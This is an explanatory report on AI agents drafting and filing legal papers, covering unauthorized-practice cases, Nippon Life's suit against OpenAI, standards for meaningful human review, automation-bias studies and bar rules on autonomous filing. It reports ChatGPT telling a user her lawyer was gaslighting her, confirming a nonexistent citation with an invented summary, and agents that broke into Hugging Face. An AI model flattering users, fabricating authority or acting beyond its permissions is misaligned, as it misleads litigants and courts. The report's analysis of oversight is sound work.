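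A court can refuse such a person's papers. On November 18, 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal did this to the disbarred lawyer who had allegedly flooded a trial court with AI-generated documents, more than 70 since April 2025 according to Hill. The court ordered the clerk to reject anything further from him in the case unless a Florida lawyer in good standing had signed it. He is an unusual self-represented litigant because he had legal training and a fraud conviction.

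Filing bans are much older than AI. Under Florida cases collected in a Florida District Courts of Appeal (2024) decision, a court may bar someone whose "repetitious and frivolous pleadings" take time away from legitimate claims. The court must first give the person notice and a chance to respond. In *Jones v. State* (2017), the Florida District Courts of Appeal reversed a ban because the trial court had skipped this step.

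A ban works well against an agent because the clerk can enforce it no matter how fast the software produces papers. But it comes late, after the court and the opponent have dealt with dozens of filings. And if the litigant cannot afford a lawyer, a ban like Florida's may end a good claim along with the bad motions. Many federal judges instead require the litigant to get permission before filing anything new, which takes more of the judge's time but still allows legitimate papers to be filed.

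### Whether the software company is practising law

Unauthorized practice of law means doing work reserved for licensed lawyers without a licence. States define that work differently. In 1933 the Illinois Supreme Court defined it to include preparing court papers, managing cases for clients, giving legal advice and "all action taken for them in matters connected with the law". People without a licence may do this work for themselves but not for others.

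The original worry was unlicensed representatives. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes *Robb v. Smith* (1841), in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. The court saw the licensing law as protecting litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

The closest precedent on software is *In re Reynoso* (2007), a bankruptcy case in the Ninth Circuit. A company sold online access to a program that took a debtor's answers, decided where they belonged on the forms and chose his exemptions, the legal grounds for keeping property from creditors. The company argued that it had only licensed software. The court held that the company had prepared the petition and practised law without a licence under California's rules, because the program did far more than transcribe the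 customer's answers.

Texas, by contrast, changed its law to allow this kind of software. In 1999 a federal judge there banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer as the unauthorized practice of law. The state legislature promptly allowed such programs if they clearly state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

No court appears to have decided whether a company engages in the unauthorized practice of law when its AI agent files papers for the public. In a state that defines the practice of law broadly, as Illinois does, the answer probably depends on how much the agent decides.

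| What the agent does | Closest comparison | Unauthorized practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a paper the user wrote and approved | A courier | No |
| Copies the user's answers onto a form she chose | A typing service | Usually not |
| Chooses her claims or exemptions and drafts the paper | The program in *Reynoso* | Quite possibly |
| Decides what to file and files it for her | The representative in *Robb* | Probably |

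Federal law adds stricter rules for non-lawyers who prepare bankruptcy petitions for a fee. Under 11 U.S.C. § 110, such a preparer may not sign for the debtor, advise her whether to file, or handle the court fee. The preparer must also sign the petition, through a responsible person if the preparer is a company. If the Tampa woman's agent recommends Chapter 7, adds her signature and pays the fee with her money, the company has probably broken this law three times, even if the petition is accurate.

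### What the DoNotPay order decided

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

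The order concerns advertising, so a company could comply by testing its agent thoroughly and describing it accurately, and still practise law without a licence. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay for unauthorized practice of law. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it, and did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law without authorization.

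### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The question is now before a federal court in Chicago. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and agreed to end her lawsuit permanently. According to the complaint, she wanted to reopen it a year later, but her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was.

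She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which the complaint says ChatGPT had drafted. The judge denied the motion three weeks later. By then she had begun a second lawsuit, and she soon added Nippon to it. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests that the judge accept certain facts as beyond dispute. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI.

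OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its product. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9.

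Nippon has the better answer to OpenAI's first argument on unauthorized practice. Illinois law generally treats companies as persons, and in *Reynoso* the company could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But Nippon made its task harder by suing, as Kalish notes, under a law written for unlicensed individuals instead of a 1917 Illinois law that specifically bars corporations from practising law.

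OpenAI's second argument is stronger. Dela Torre chose to file, and a person can consult a book on court procedure without making its publisher her lawyer. In *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court allowed the sale of a do-it-yourself book on avoiding probate, largely because the author was not advising any particular reader. Nippon can answer that ChatGPT read Dela Torre's letter and drafted papers for her case. If ChatGPT had also decided when to file the motions and submitted them, OpenAI would struggle to argue that she had only used a research aid.

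Nippon also claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and aided an abuse of the court process, which raises the question of intent. Nippon cites OpenAI's own report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is awkward for a company that describes ChatGPT as predicting words. But the report concerns different models doing a different task, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended toward an insurer in 2025.

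Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product design. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The essay calls this a disclaimer rather than a safeguard because the system had not changed. For an agent that can file legal documents, a real safeguard might be software that refuses to reopen a settled case until the user has spoken to a lawyer.

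A finding of unauthorized practice could also hurt the user, because some courts treat papers that a nonlawyer files for someone else as void. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected an automatic rule in *Downtown Disposal Services v. City of Chicago* (2012) and lets judges consider whether the litigant acted in good faith. A debtor who trusted a product that sounded licensed would have a good argument for letting her case continue, but she would have to make it without a lawyer.

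### The case for letting people use AI

For many people, the alternative to AI is no legal help. Low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, cited by Williams. Bloomberg Law reports that the United States ranks 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice in the World Justice Project's 2025 index.

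AI can clarify a claim that a judge might otherwise struggle to follow. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, told a conference that she had seen "better pleadings" and more informed responses from self-represented litigants, but also invented cases. If a tenant can explain in order what her landlord did and when, the judge is more likely to notice a valid claim.

Shah and Levy's data on outcomes give this argument some support. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals went from about 60% before AI to 63% after, other losses from 19% to 13%, and settlements from about 20% to 23%. The results hardly changed although the number of cases doubled, so more people got something from going to court. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many of these people were probably new to the courts, since represented cases did not decline, though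 some might have hired a lawyer in earlier years.

*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found no improvement in win rates. It also found that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints from self-represented litigants when the wording suggested AI use, and tended to dismiss them earlier. This does not show that AI weakened the complaints. People may turn to a chatbot because several lawyers have already told them that their case is poor.

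The burden on courts and opponents is also considerable. Every extra motion takes a judge's time, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Opponents have to answer papers that should never have been filed, and lawyers for employers told Bloomberg Law that the volume prolongs cases and raises the cost of settling them. Some opponents, such as a small landlord or a former spouse, may be unable to pay a lawyer to answer forty motions.

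The user herself may be worse off. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI's legal writing. Dela Torre's papers cited a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that did not exist at the citation given. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT confirmed the false citation and supplied a summary. A real Illinois decision has the same name and also concerns arbitration, so a layperson who searched for the name might have thought the citation was sound.

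Her conversations with the software may also become evidence against her. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that the other side could see a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his defence. A Michigan judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT records the same month, so the law is unsettled. An agent's log could reveal more than a chat, including the filings its user considered and rejected.

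These burdens justify limits on what an agent can file, but not keeping AI from people who have no lawyer. Companies and their lawyers use it too. Georgetown Law warns about bulk debt collectors, who often win because the person they sue never responds. A chatbot that helps that person file a simple answer on time provides a large benefit and puts little burden on the court.

### Safeguards that work without a lawyer

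A self-represented litigant can check some facts better than a lawyer can, such as her income, her address and whether she received a letter. An agent should therefore show her each fact in plain language and ask her to confirm it against the original document, such as a pay stub. Asking her to confirm that the legal argument is sound would add a step but provide very little protection.

Filings need a check from outside the tool, and courts could provide one by having their filing portals compare each citation with a case database and show the filer any that are missing. Williams describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which software reliably caught nonexistent cases but not misdescribed ones. The detector that found the most errors (83%) also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The portal should therefore warn filers about missing cases but still let them file,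 because an automatic rejection could make someone with a valid claim miss a deadline.

Limits on how often a litigant can file would protect courts and opponents earlier than a ban does. As soon as the filings become excessive, a judge could allow the litigant only one pending motion at a time, except in emergencies. Companies could build a similar limit into their agents. Such a limit should never block an answer to a lawsuit or a notice of appeal, since a user who misses either can lose her case.

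The bankruptcy rules for petition preparers are a good model for regulating the companies that provide these agents. If every legal document named the company whose agent had prepared it, a judge who saw the same invented case cited in thirty lawsuits could order that company to explain. England has gone further by authorising an AI-based law firm, which gives its regulator a business to supervise.

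A user needs advice from a person before she takes a step she cannot undo. Most states allow a lawyer to take on just part of a case, and Bloomberg Law reports that many clients now want a lawyer only to review and revise documents, which one lawyer suspects AI has written. In an hour, a lawyer could tell the Tampa woman whether she qualifies for Chapter 7 and what property she might lose. If she waits until after she files her petition, the lawyer might only be able to confirm that she is in the wrong kind of case. An agent sold to people without lawyers should stop before such a step and give the user the number of the local legal aid office, even though some callers will not get an appointment.

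## When human approval is real review

An agent that asks for approval before filing protects the client only if someone considers the filing before agreeing to it. Meaningful review is human checking thorough enough that the reviewer approves the document on their own judgment. American courts were already working out what falls short of this in the 1990s, because debt collectors had begun using computers to produce letters and lawsuits in lawyers' names.

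### Letters and lawsuits by the thousand

In *Clomon v. Jackson* (Cabranes, 1993), a collection agency's computer put each debtor's name and balance into a form demand letter and sent more letters on a schedule if the debtor did not respond. The agency wrote to about a million people a year this way. It had a program for assessing whether its data were reliable, but nobody looked at a debtor's file until the debtor replied. The letters were misleading because the lawyer who supposedly sent them had approved only the forms and the procedure. A lawyer who approves only an AI agent's templates and settings is in much the same position.

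The best-known case about lawsuits came from New Jersey, where the law firm Pressler & Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of $8,021.57. Staff and software had checked his file for missing data, bankruptcy and an expired limitation period, then filled in a standard complaint. A lawyer checked that the complaint on one screen matched the client's data on another. The firm's computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

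The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10 (McNulty, 2017, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*). He reviewed 300 to 400 on an average day and as many as 1,000 on some days, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Federal Trade Commission* (2015), which supported Bock. At 1,000, a lawyer who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than 29 seconds for each complaint.

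Judge McNulty ruled for Bock in 2014. He held that a signed collection complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. He wrote, "Whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it," but did not set a minimum time.

The firm appealed, but the appeals court never decided whether McNulty was right. Rendell (2016), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, sent the case back because the Supreme Court had just clarified what harm a person must suffer to sue in federal court. In May 2017 McNulty found that Bock had suffered such a harm and restored the judgment, with damages of $1,000. His ruling on the four-second review is therefore one trial judge's view, though the brief cites several appeals courts that had taken a similar approach to letters.

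The two screens were at least as serious a problem as the four seconds, which get most of the attention. Both screens showed information from the same client, which had bought the debt from a company that had bought it from the bank. If the balance was wrong in the client's spreadsheet, it was wrong on both screens, and the lawyer could have compared them for an hour without noticing. The Tampa bankruptcy firm would have the same problem if a lawyer checked the income in a petition against the agent's summary of the pay stubs instead of the pay stubs.

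### What federal regulators demanded

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that helped write the brief, also sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that its staff and software mass-produced collection suits. The CFPB said that one lawyer there had signed more than 130,000 suits in two years. Goodwin (2015), a law firm's summary of the case, gives the alleged rate as about 1,300 complaints a week, each reviewed for less than a minute.

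Between 2009 and 2014, the Hanna firm dropped more than 40,000 suits in Georgia alone. The CFPB believed the firm did so largely because it could not prove its claims. The firm settled, so no court tested these allegations at trial. It agreed to pay $3.1 million, to sue only after a lawyer had reviewed specific documents about the debt, and to keep a record of each review.

The CFPB later took action against Pressler & Pressler too. It found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case and sometimes less than 30 seconds. Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer* reports that the agency took these times from the firm's software, and that only 19 of its more than 300 employees were lawyers. The software lawyers use to approve an agent's filings will probably keep similar records, and an opponent who doubts the review may ask to see them.

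Regulators do not always win these cases. In 2018 a federal judge in Ohio rejected the CFPB's claim that demand letters from the firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis were misleading, because the firm's lawyers had been meaningfully involved in the collection process. In 2019 the agency proposed to define how much review of a court paper would be enough, but it left that provision out of its final rule, so lawyers still have no set review time to aim for.

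Sworn statements raised the same problem during the foreclosure crisis. Employees of large mortgage companies signed affidavits about loans they knew nothing about, a practice known as robo-signing. One employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, roughly one every working minute. In 2012 five of the largest companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, partly over these affidavits.

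The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Term Sheet* (2012) required signers to personally review reliable evidence of the default and to sign only when the form was complete. To address why signers had not been doing this, it also required the companies to employ enough people to give each signer "reasonable time" to verify a document, and barred them from paying by volume in a way that encouraged haste. A law firm that sets its paralegals a daily target for approving an agent's work would recreate that incentive.

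### The tests behind these cases

Together, the decisions and settlements suggest four conditions for a meaningful review:

- The reviewer considers the individual case. In *Clomon*, approving the system in advance was not enough.
- The reviewer has a reason to trust the facts beyond the system's own output. The brief quotes *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), in which the Second Circuit held that "merely being told by a client that a debt is overdue is not enough".
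- The reviewer makes a judgment. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the Seventh Circuit was unimpressed by a lawyer who looked for missing data, typing errors and bankruptcies, because a clerk could have done the same.
- The reviewer has enough time to do this and is free to say no.

A lawyer can meet all of these conditions and still use software to help with the review. In *Boyd v. Wexler* (2001), the Seventh Circuit accepted that a lawyer could delegate part of the review to a paralegal "or even a computer program", as long as the lawyer made the final judgment about whether the debt was valid. An agent could therefore find the pay stubs, compare them with the petition and highlight differences, but the lawyer would have to decide whether the woman in Tampa qualifies for Chapter 7 and should file.

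These cases are limited as precedents for AI agents because most of them apply a consumer protection law under which the test is whether an unsophisticated debtor would be misled, so a company that receives an agent's motion could not sue under it. But McNulty took the second half of his test partly from Rule 11, which applies to all federal civil cases. These decisions would therefore be a natural place to start for a judge deciding whether a lawyer made a reasonable inquiry before approving an agent's motion.

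A high approval rate proves little about the quality of review. The New Jersey lawyer approved 98.5% of the complaints he saw that day, which could mean that the drafts were good or that he was not really reading them. Williams suggests instead measuring how often a reviewer accepts correct work and how often they catch incorrect work. A firm can learn the second rate only if it knows which papers contained errors.

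### How well professionals catch AI errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence that should lead a person to reject it. The experiment closest to legal practice is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic assignments, some without AI and some with one of two tools. Both tools made the students considerably faster and usually improved their work. Compared with work done without AI, the finished assignments contained more invented material when students used OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model, and about the same amount when they used Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources. The students could have checked anything they submitted, so the inventions in their work are errors they missed or never looked for. The researchers did not plant errors, though, so the experiment does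 not show what share the students caught.

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues tested this more directly by having 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half saw only sound suggestions, and the other half saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, where many doctors failed to reject the bad suggestions despite their training.

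Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in an earlier study. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This is worrying for any firm that has its most junior lawyer approve an agent's work.

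A better tool may also make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less effort on each application and made less accurate judgments than those with the weaker AI.

Review is difficult partly because people tend to overlook what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

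A better agent can leave clients safer even if lawyers catch a smaller share of its errors, unless the errors they miss are unusually harmful. Suppose the same miss rates applied to a lawyer who reviews 1,000 filings. If 10% of the filings contain an error, the lawyer misses 16 of the 100 errors. If a better agent makes errors in only 1%, the lawyer misses 3 of the 10.

None of these experiments tested practising lawyers or asked anyone to approve an agent's filing. Lawyers might do better than the doctors because they risk a sanction and can look up a citation, while a radiologist can't look up the right answer for a new patient. They might also do worse, since the volunteers knew that researchers were watching and didn't have a backlog of petitions. The sanctions cases show that lawyers miss some errors, but nobody knows how many they catch.

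### How often legal AI is wrong

How many errors a reviewer has to catch depends on the tool. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025.

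These figures leave out real cases that the model misdescribed, so they understate the errors. They are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, or about legal products that look up each case. But they show that a firm cannot assume a newer model will be more accurate at a particular task. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives the reviewer more to check.

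Even a low error rate per citation adds up over a whole brief. If each of 20 citations independently has a 1.23% chance of being wrong, the brief has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation. At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. Real errors probably cluster on difficult points, so somewhat fewer briefs would be affected.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and had it check 1,300 passages, mostly from real appeal briefs in which they had planted errors. It found 84.4% of the bad citations, though only about four in ten of its warnings were right. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references. A lawyer can use such a checker to decide where to look first, but should not treat a passage without a warning as verified.

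Legal research products have improved since Magesh and colleagues tested them in 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published the results of giving 200 research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On questions like these, a lawyer who reviews an answer from general knowledge may be less reliable than the tool, and has to check the sources for the review to add anything.

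Longer assignments are harder. In January 2026 Mercor published *APEX-Agents*, a test in which agents used files and software to complete tasks from corporate law, investment banking and consulting. The best model completed 24% of them on its first attempt. Newer models have very likely done better. The test also doesn't measure how often an agent would choose the wrong case or deadline, because its tasks ended with work for a colleague rather than a filing.

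A reviewer also needs to know whether a tool will decline to answer instead of guessing. The independent firm Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. If a model with that rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline about 16, so about 24% of all its responses would be wrong, not 59%.

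The differences between models are large. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are not error rates for legal work, and an agent that can search a database has less need to guess. But a model that tends to guess is more likely to fill a gap in a client's file, such as a missing date, with something plausible, and the reviewer will see no sign that anything was missing.

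### The argument over how much to check

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier experience with the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, they need not necessarily read every contract in full.

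The opinion is stricter about court papers. Before submitting an AI's work, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and omitted controlling decisions. A lawyer therefore cannot use the contracts example to justify reviewing only a sample of an agent's motions.

Critics of the flexible approach doubt that experience with a tool is as reliable a guide as it seems. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents, then asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The tool feels familiar, but her experience is with a different task. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a Mississippi case that Williams discusses, a firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. The policy did not specify how much verification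 the tool and the task required.

Even a large sample cannot rule out a rare error. If the Tampa firm checks 100 of its agent's petitions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At fifty petitions a month, that rate would produce one or two bad ones.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues against spot checks. It reduces a language model to a simple calculation that chooses among four kinds of text: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled question and falsehood. A short list of numbers represents each kind, and at every step the model adds the kind that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. In a simulation based on *Mata v. Avianca*, the model repeats the facts, adds six pieces of correct law and then produces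 a false one. A lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs of such a draft would start to trust it just before the false law appeared.

The simulation is weak evidence about real models, because the researchers chose the numbers that produce the switch. They gave correct law a value of 0.8 in the direction that matters most and falsehood a value of 0.9, so a long enough run of correct law makes falsehood the better match. If they had given falsehood 0.8 or less, the switch would never have happened. Their practical advice is sound without the simulation, because the first few pages of a brief usually contain the procedural history and the most familiar law, which makes them a poor sample of the whole.

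Yuvaraj (2025) warns of a "verification-value paradox", in which the time AI saves in drafting is spent verifying the draft, so the net benefit may be negligible. Exhaustive checking may also tire reviewers and cause them to miss errors, as the experiments with rare targets suggest.

Whether the paradox holds depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. If a paralegal needs three hours to prepare a bankruptcy petition, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to compare an agent's version with the client's documents, the firm would save most of that time even if the reviewer checked every figure. Legal research is different because looking for omissions means repeating much of the search. For that kind of work, Williams suggests dividing the task and giving the tool only the parts that someone can verify.

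Matching the amount of review to the tool and the task is reasonable for a summary that stays inside the firm, but a lawyer who uses an agent should also consider whether anyone could correct a mistake. Checking a sample of meeting reminders is enough if someone will notice and correct a wrong one in time. Every notice of dismissal needs review, even if the agent has never made a mistake with one.

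### Checking the act as well as the document

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the contents of documents, but an agent can also do the wrong thing with a document that contains no errors. In *Williams v Williams*, a procedurally correct application ended the wrong marriage because someone had chosen the wrong file. A lawyer who proofread the application would have found nothing to change.

A person who approves an act therefore needs to check several things that may not appear in the text at all:

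| What to check | What to compare it with | A mistake that proofreading would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The court named in the lawyer's instructions | The agent files in state court a motion meant for the federal case |
| Case | The case number and the parties' names on the docket | The agent opens the file of another client with the same surname |
| Version | The file that the lawyer last read | The agent uploads an earlier draft with the same title |
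| Recipient | The lawyers currently listed for the other side | The agent emails a lawyer who left the case last month |
| Date | The rule and the docket entry that started the period | The agent schedules a notice of appeal for the day after the deadline |

These checks are easier than reviewing a legal argument. Each usually has one right answer, which the reviewer can find in a minute or two, so the verification-value paradox hardly applies. Software should also be good at these comparisons. But the reviewer has to look at the docket or the instructions themselves, not the agent's description of them, for the same reason that the New Jersey lawyer's second screen was no help.

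The reviewer also has to decide whether to take the step at all. A settlement email can have the right recipient, amount and date and still be wrong to send because the client has not agreed. Before approving it, the reviewer should look for agreement in the client's own words, such as an email accepting the figure.

Someone should do the final check just before the agent acts, because a delay can make a correct document wrong. The income test for Chapter 7 uses a debtor's average income over the six full calendar months before the month of filing. Suppose the woman in Tampa earned $4,000 a month from May to October and $6,000 in November. Her lawyer reviews the papers on the evening of November 30 and correctly approves an average of $4,000. If the agent files them after midnight, the six months run from June to November and the average is $4,333, so the papers the lawyer approved now understate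 her income.

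## The oversight that bar regulators now require, and how to build it

California's state bar has told lawyers not to let AI agents file court papers on their own. New York's has approved guidelines that cover agents, Florida's is considering an opinion on them, and England's regulator has authorised a law firm built around AI. All four hold lawyers responsible for what the software does. They differ on which steps a person must approve, and most of their guidance is advisory, so ignoring it does not necessarily break a rule.

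### California's ban on autonomous filing

The State Bar of California's Practical Guidance has the most specific requirements. A lawyer must review and approve every document before an agent sends it to a court, and lawyers "must not permit AI systems to autonomously file documents". The guidance also bars agents from communicating with the court or making representations on the lawyer's behalf, so an agent would violate it by emailing a judge's clerk to ask for a new hearing date.

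The word "autonomously" seems to allow an agent to upload a motion after a lawyer has approved it, but it does not allow an agent to file under a standing instruction. A lawyer who tells an agent to file every credit counselling certificate as it arrives may have validly signed each one under the federal rules, but has not given each one the review California expects.

Outside court, lawyers must limit which emails, client files and calendars an agent can open, and must monitor what it does. The State Bar is particularly concerned about agents that carry information from one client's case into another's. An agent may not send client information out of the firm without "appropriate safeguards and human review". Under a strict reading, this rule covers even a text reminding a client of a meeting. A firm could argue that a lawyer reviewed the template, but it is unclear from the guidance whether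 that is enough.

The guidance does not bind lawyers by itself. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presents it as a resource that reminds attorneys of duties they already have. To discipline a lawyer, the State Bar would have to show a breach of a rule or statute. That would be easy if an agent filed a brief full of invented cases, but harder if it filed an accurate motion that the lawyer had not read.

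The ban also appears to be a precaution, since the State Bar has not pointed to a case in which an agent filed something by itself. Its working group watched live demonstrations of agents, but the three disciplinary matters the State Bar publicised in April 2026 concerned fabricated authorities in court papers, the familiar problem with drafting tools.

The California Supreme Court started this work in August 2025, when it directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance, including guidance on agents, to the comments to the conduct rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the version released for a second round of comment in June. That version would require lawyers to use professional judgment about "all aspects" of their use of AI, including inputs and outputs, which addresses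 much of the Daily Journal's complaint that an earlier draft covered only the output. But the summary does not cover filing by agents, so the State Bar's clearest rule on agents would remain in its guidance.

The amendments are not in force. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for public comment again until January 12, 2027, and the California Supreme Court would then have to adopt them. They would change only the comments to the rules, which, under California's Rule 1.0, help lawyers interpret the rules but are not a basis for discipline.

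### The statute that takes effect in January

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor signed on September 30, will bind lawyers directly starting January 1, 2027. Its main sentence, as quoted by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." Writing before the signing, the company expected the State Bar to handle violations by attorneys.

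How much the ban covers depends on what counts as delegating the practice of law. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" makes the ban sound narrower than the statute's wording does. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports a similar reading by the law firm Holland & Knight, which thinks attorneys may still use AI to help with research, drafting and correspondence if they remain responsible for the legal judgment.

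Neither reading mentions filing. California courts have long defined the practice of law to include performing services in a pending court case, so a lawyer who lets an agent both decide to file a motion and file it has probably delegated the practice of law. If she approves the motion first and the agent only uploads it, she has a good argument that she delegated only the delivery.

Another part of the statute, which is easier to apply, bars attorneys from filing a paper containing citations they have not personally verified. Holland & Knight points out that this covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. If an agent files an unread brief overnight, the lawyer breaks this requirement even if every citation is correct. A one-page notice of dismissal could do the client far more harm, but it cites no cases, so only the ban on delegation would apply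 to it.

Carolino summarizes the confidentiality provision as barring attorneys from entering confidential or personally identifying information into a generative AI system. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from reading a client's pay stubs. Holland & Knight reads the provision more narrowly, as possibly ruling out some publicly available consumer tools. A firm should work out before January whether its agent may read client files, since the agent is of little use without them.

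### New York, Florida and the question of delegated filing

The New York State Bar Association covers agents in Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The heading implies that a lawyer can authorize software to act. Guideline 9E is grouped under supervision, while California put its filing ban under candor to the court. This difference may matter in a dispute, because a supervisor ordinarily has to make reasonable efforts, whereas a lawyer's duty of candor is personal. A New York lawyer whose agent files a motion also has to consider Guideline 8A, on court submissions.

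Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not amend the state's conduct rules. New York's court rule on AI, Part 161, has more force, but it concerns what goes into court papers and lets individual judges set their own requirements.

Florida's proposed opinion would leave work that requires a lawyer's own judgment to lawyers. As Robert reports, agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. Lawyers should tell clients when an AI program is communicating with them and when an agent is recording them. They should also warn clients that chats with an outside AI provider may not be privileged. The first vote on the proposal is due in the week of December 7, 2026.

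For motions, Florida's test would probably lead to much the same result as California's, because deciding whether to file takes judgment and uploading the document does not. The result is less clear for settlement. If an agent drafts a $45,000 counteroffer for the injured cyclist and her lawyer reads it, agrees and sends it, the lawyer has probably negotiated with the help of software. But if the agent exchanges six offers with the insurer and the lawyer approves only the last, the agent has done most of the negotiating, even though a person approved the binding act.

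Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write that bar councils have not yet decided whether advocates can hand their filings over to AI agents. That may be true in India, where "bar council" and "advocate" are the usual terms and on which their October 2026 book centres, but it is wrong as a general claim because California's board had approved its ban in May. They argue more convincingly that holding the lawyer answerable for every filing is a complete solution for software that drafts but not for software that files.

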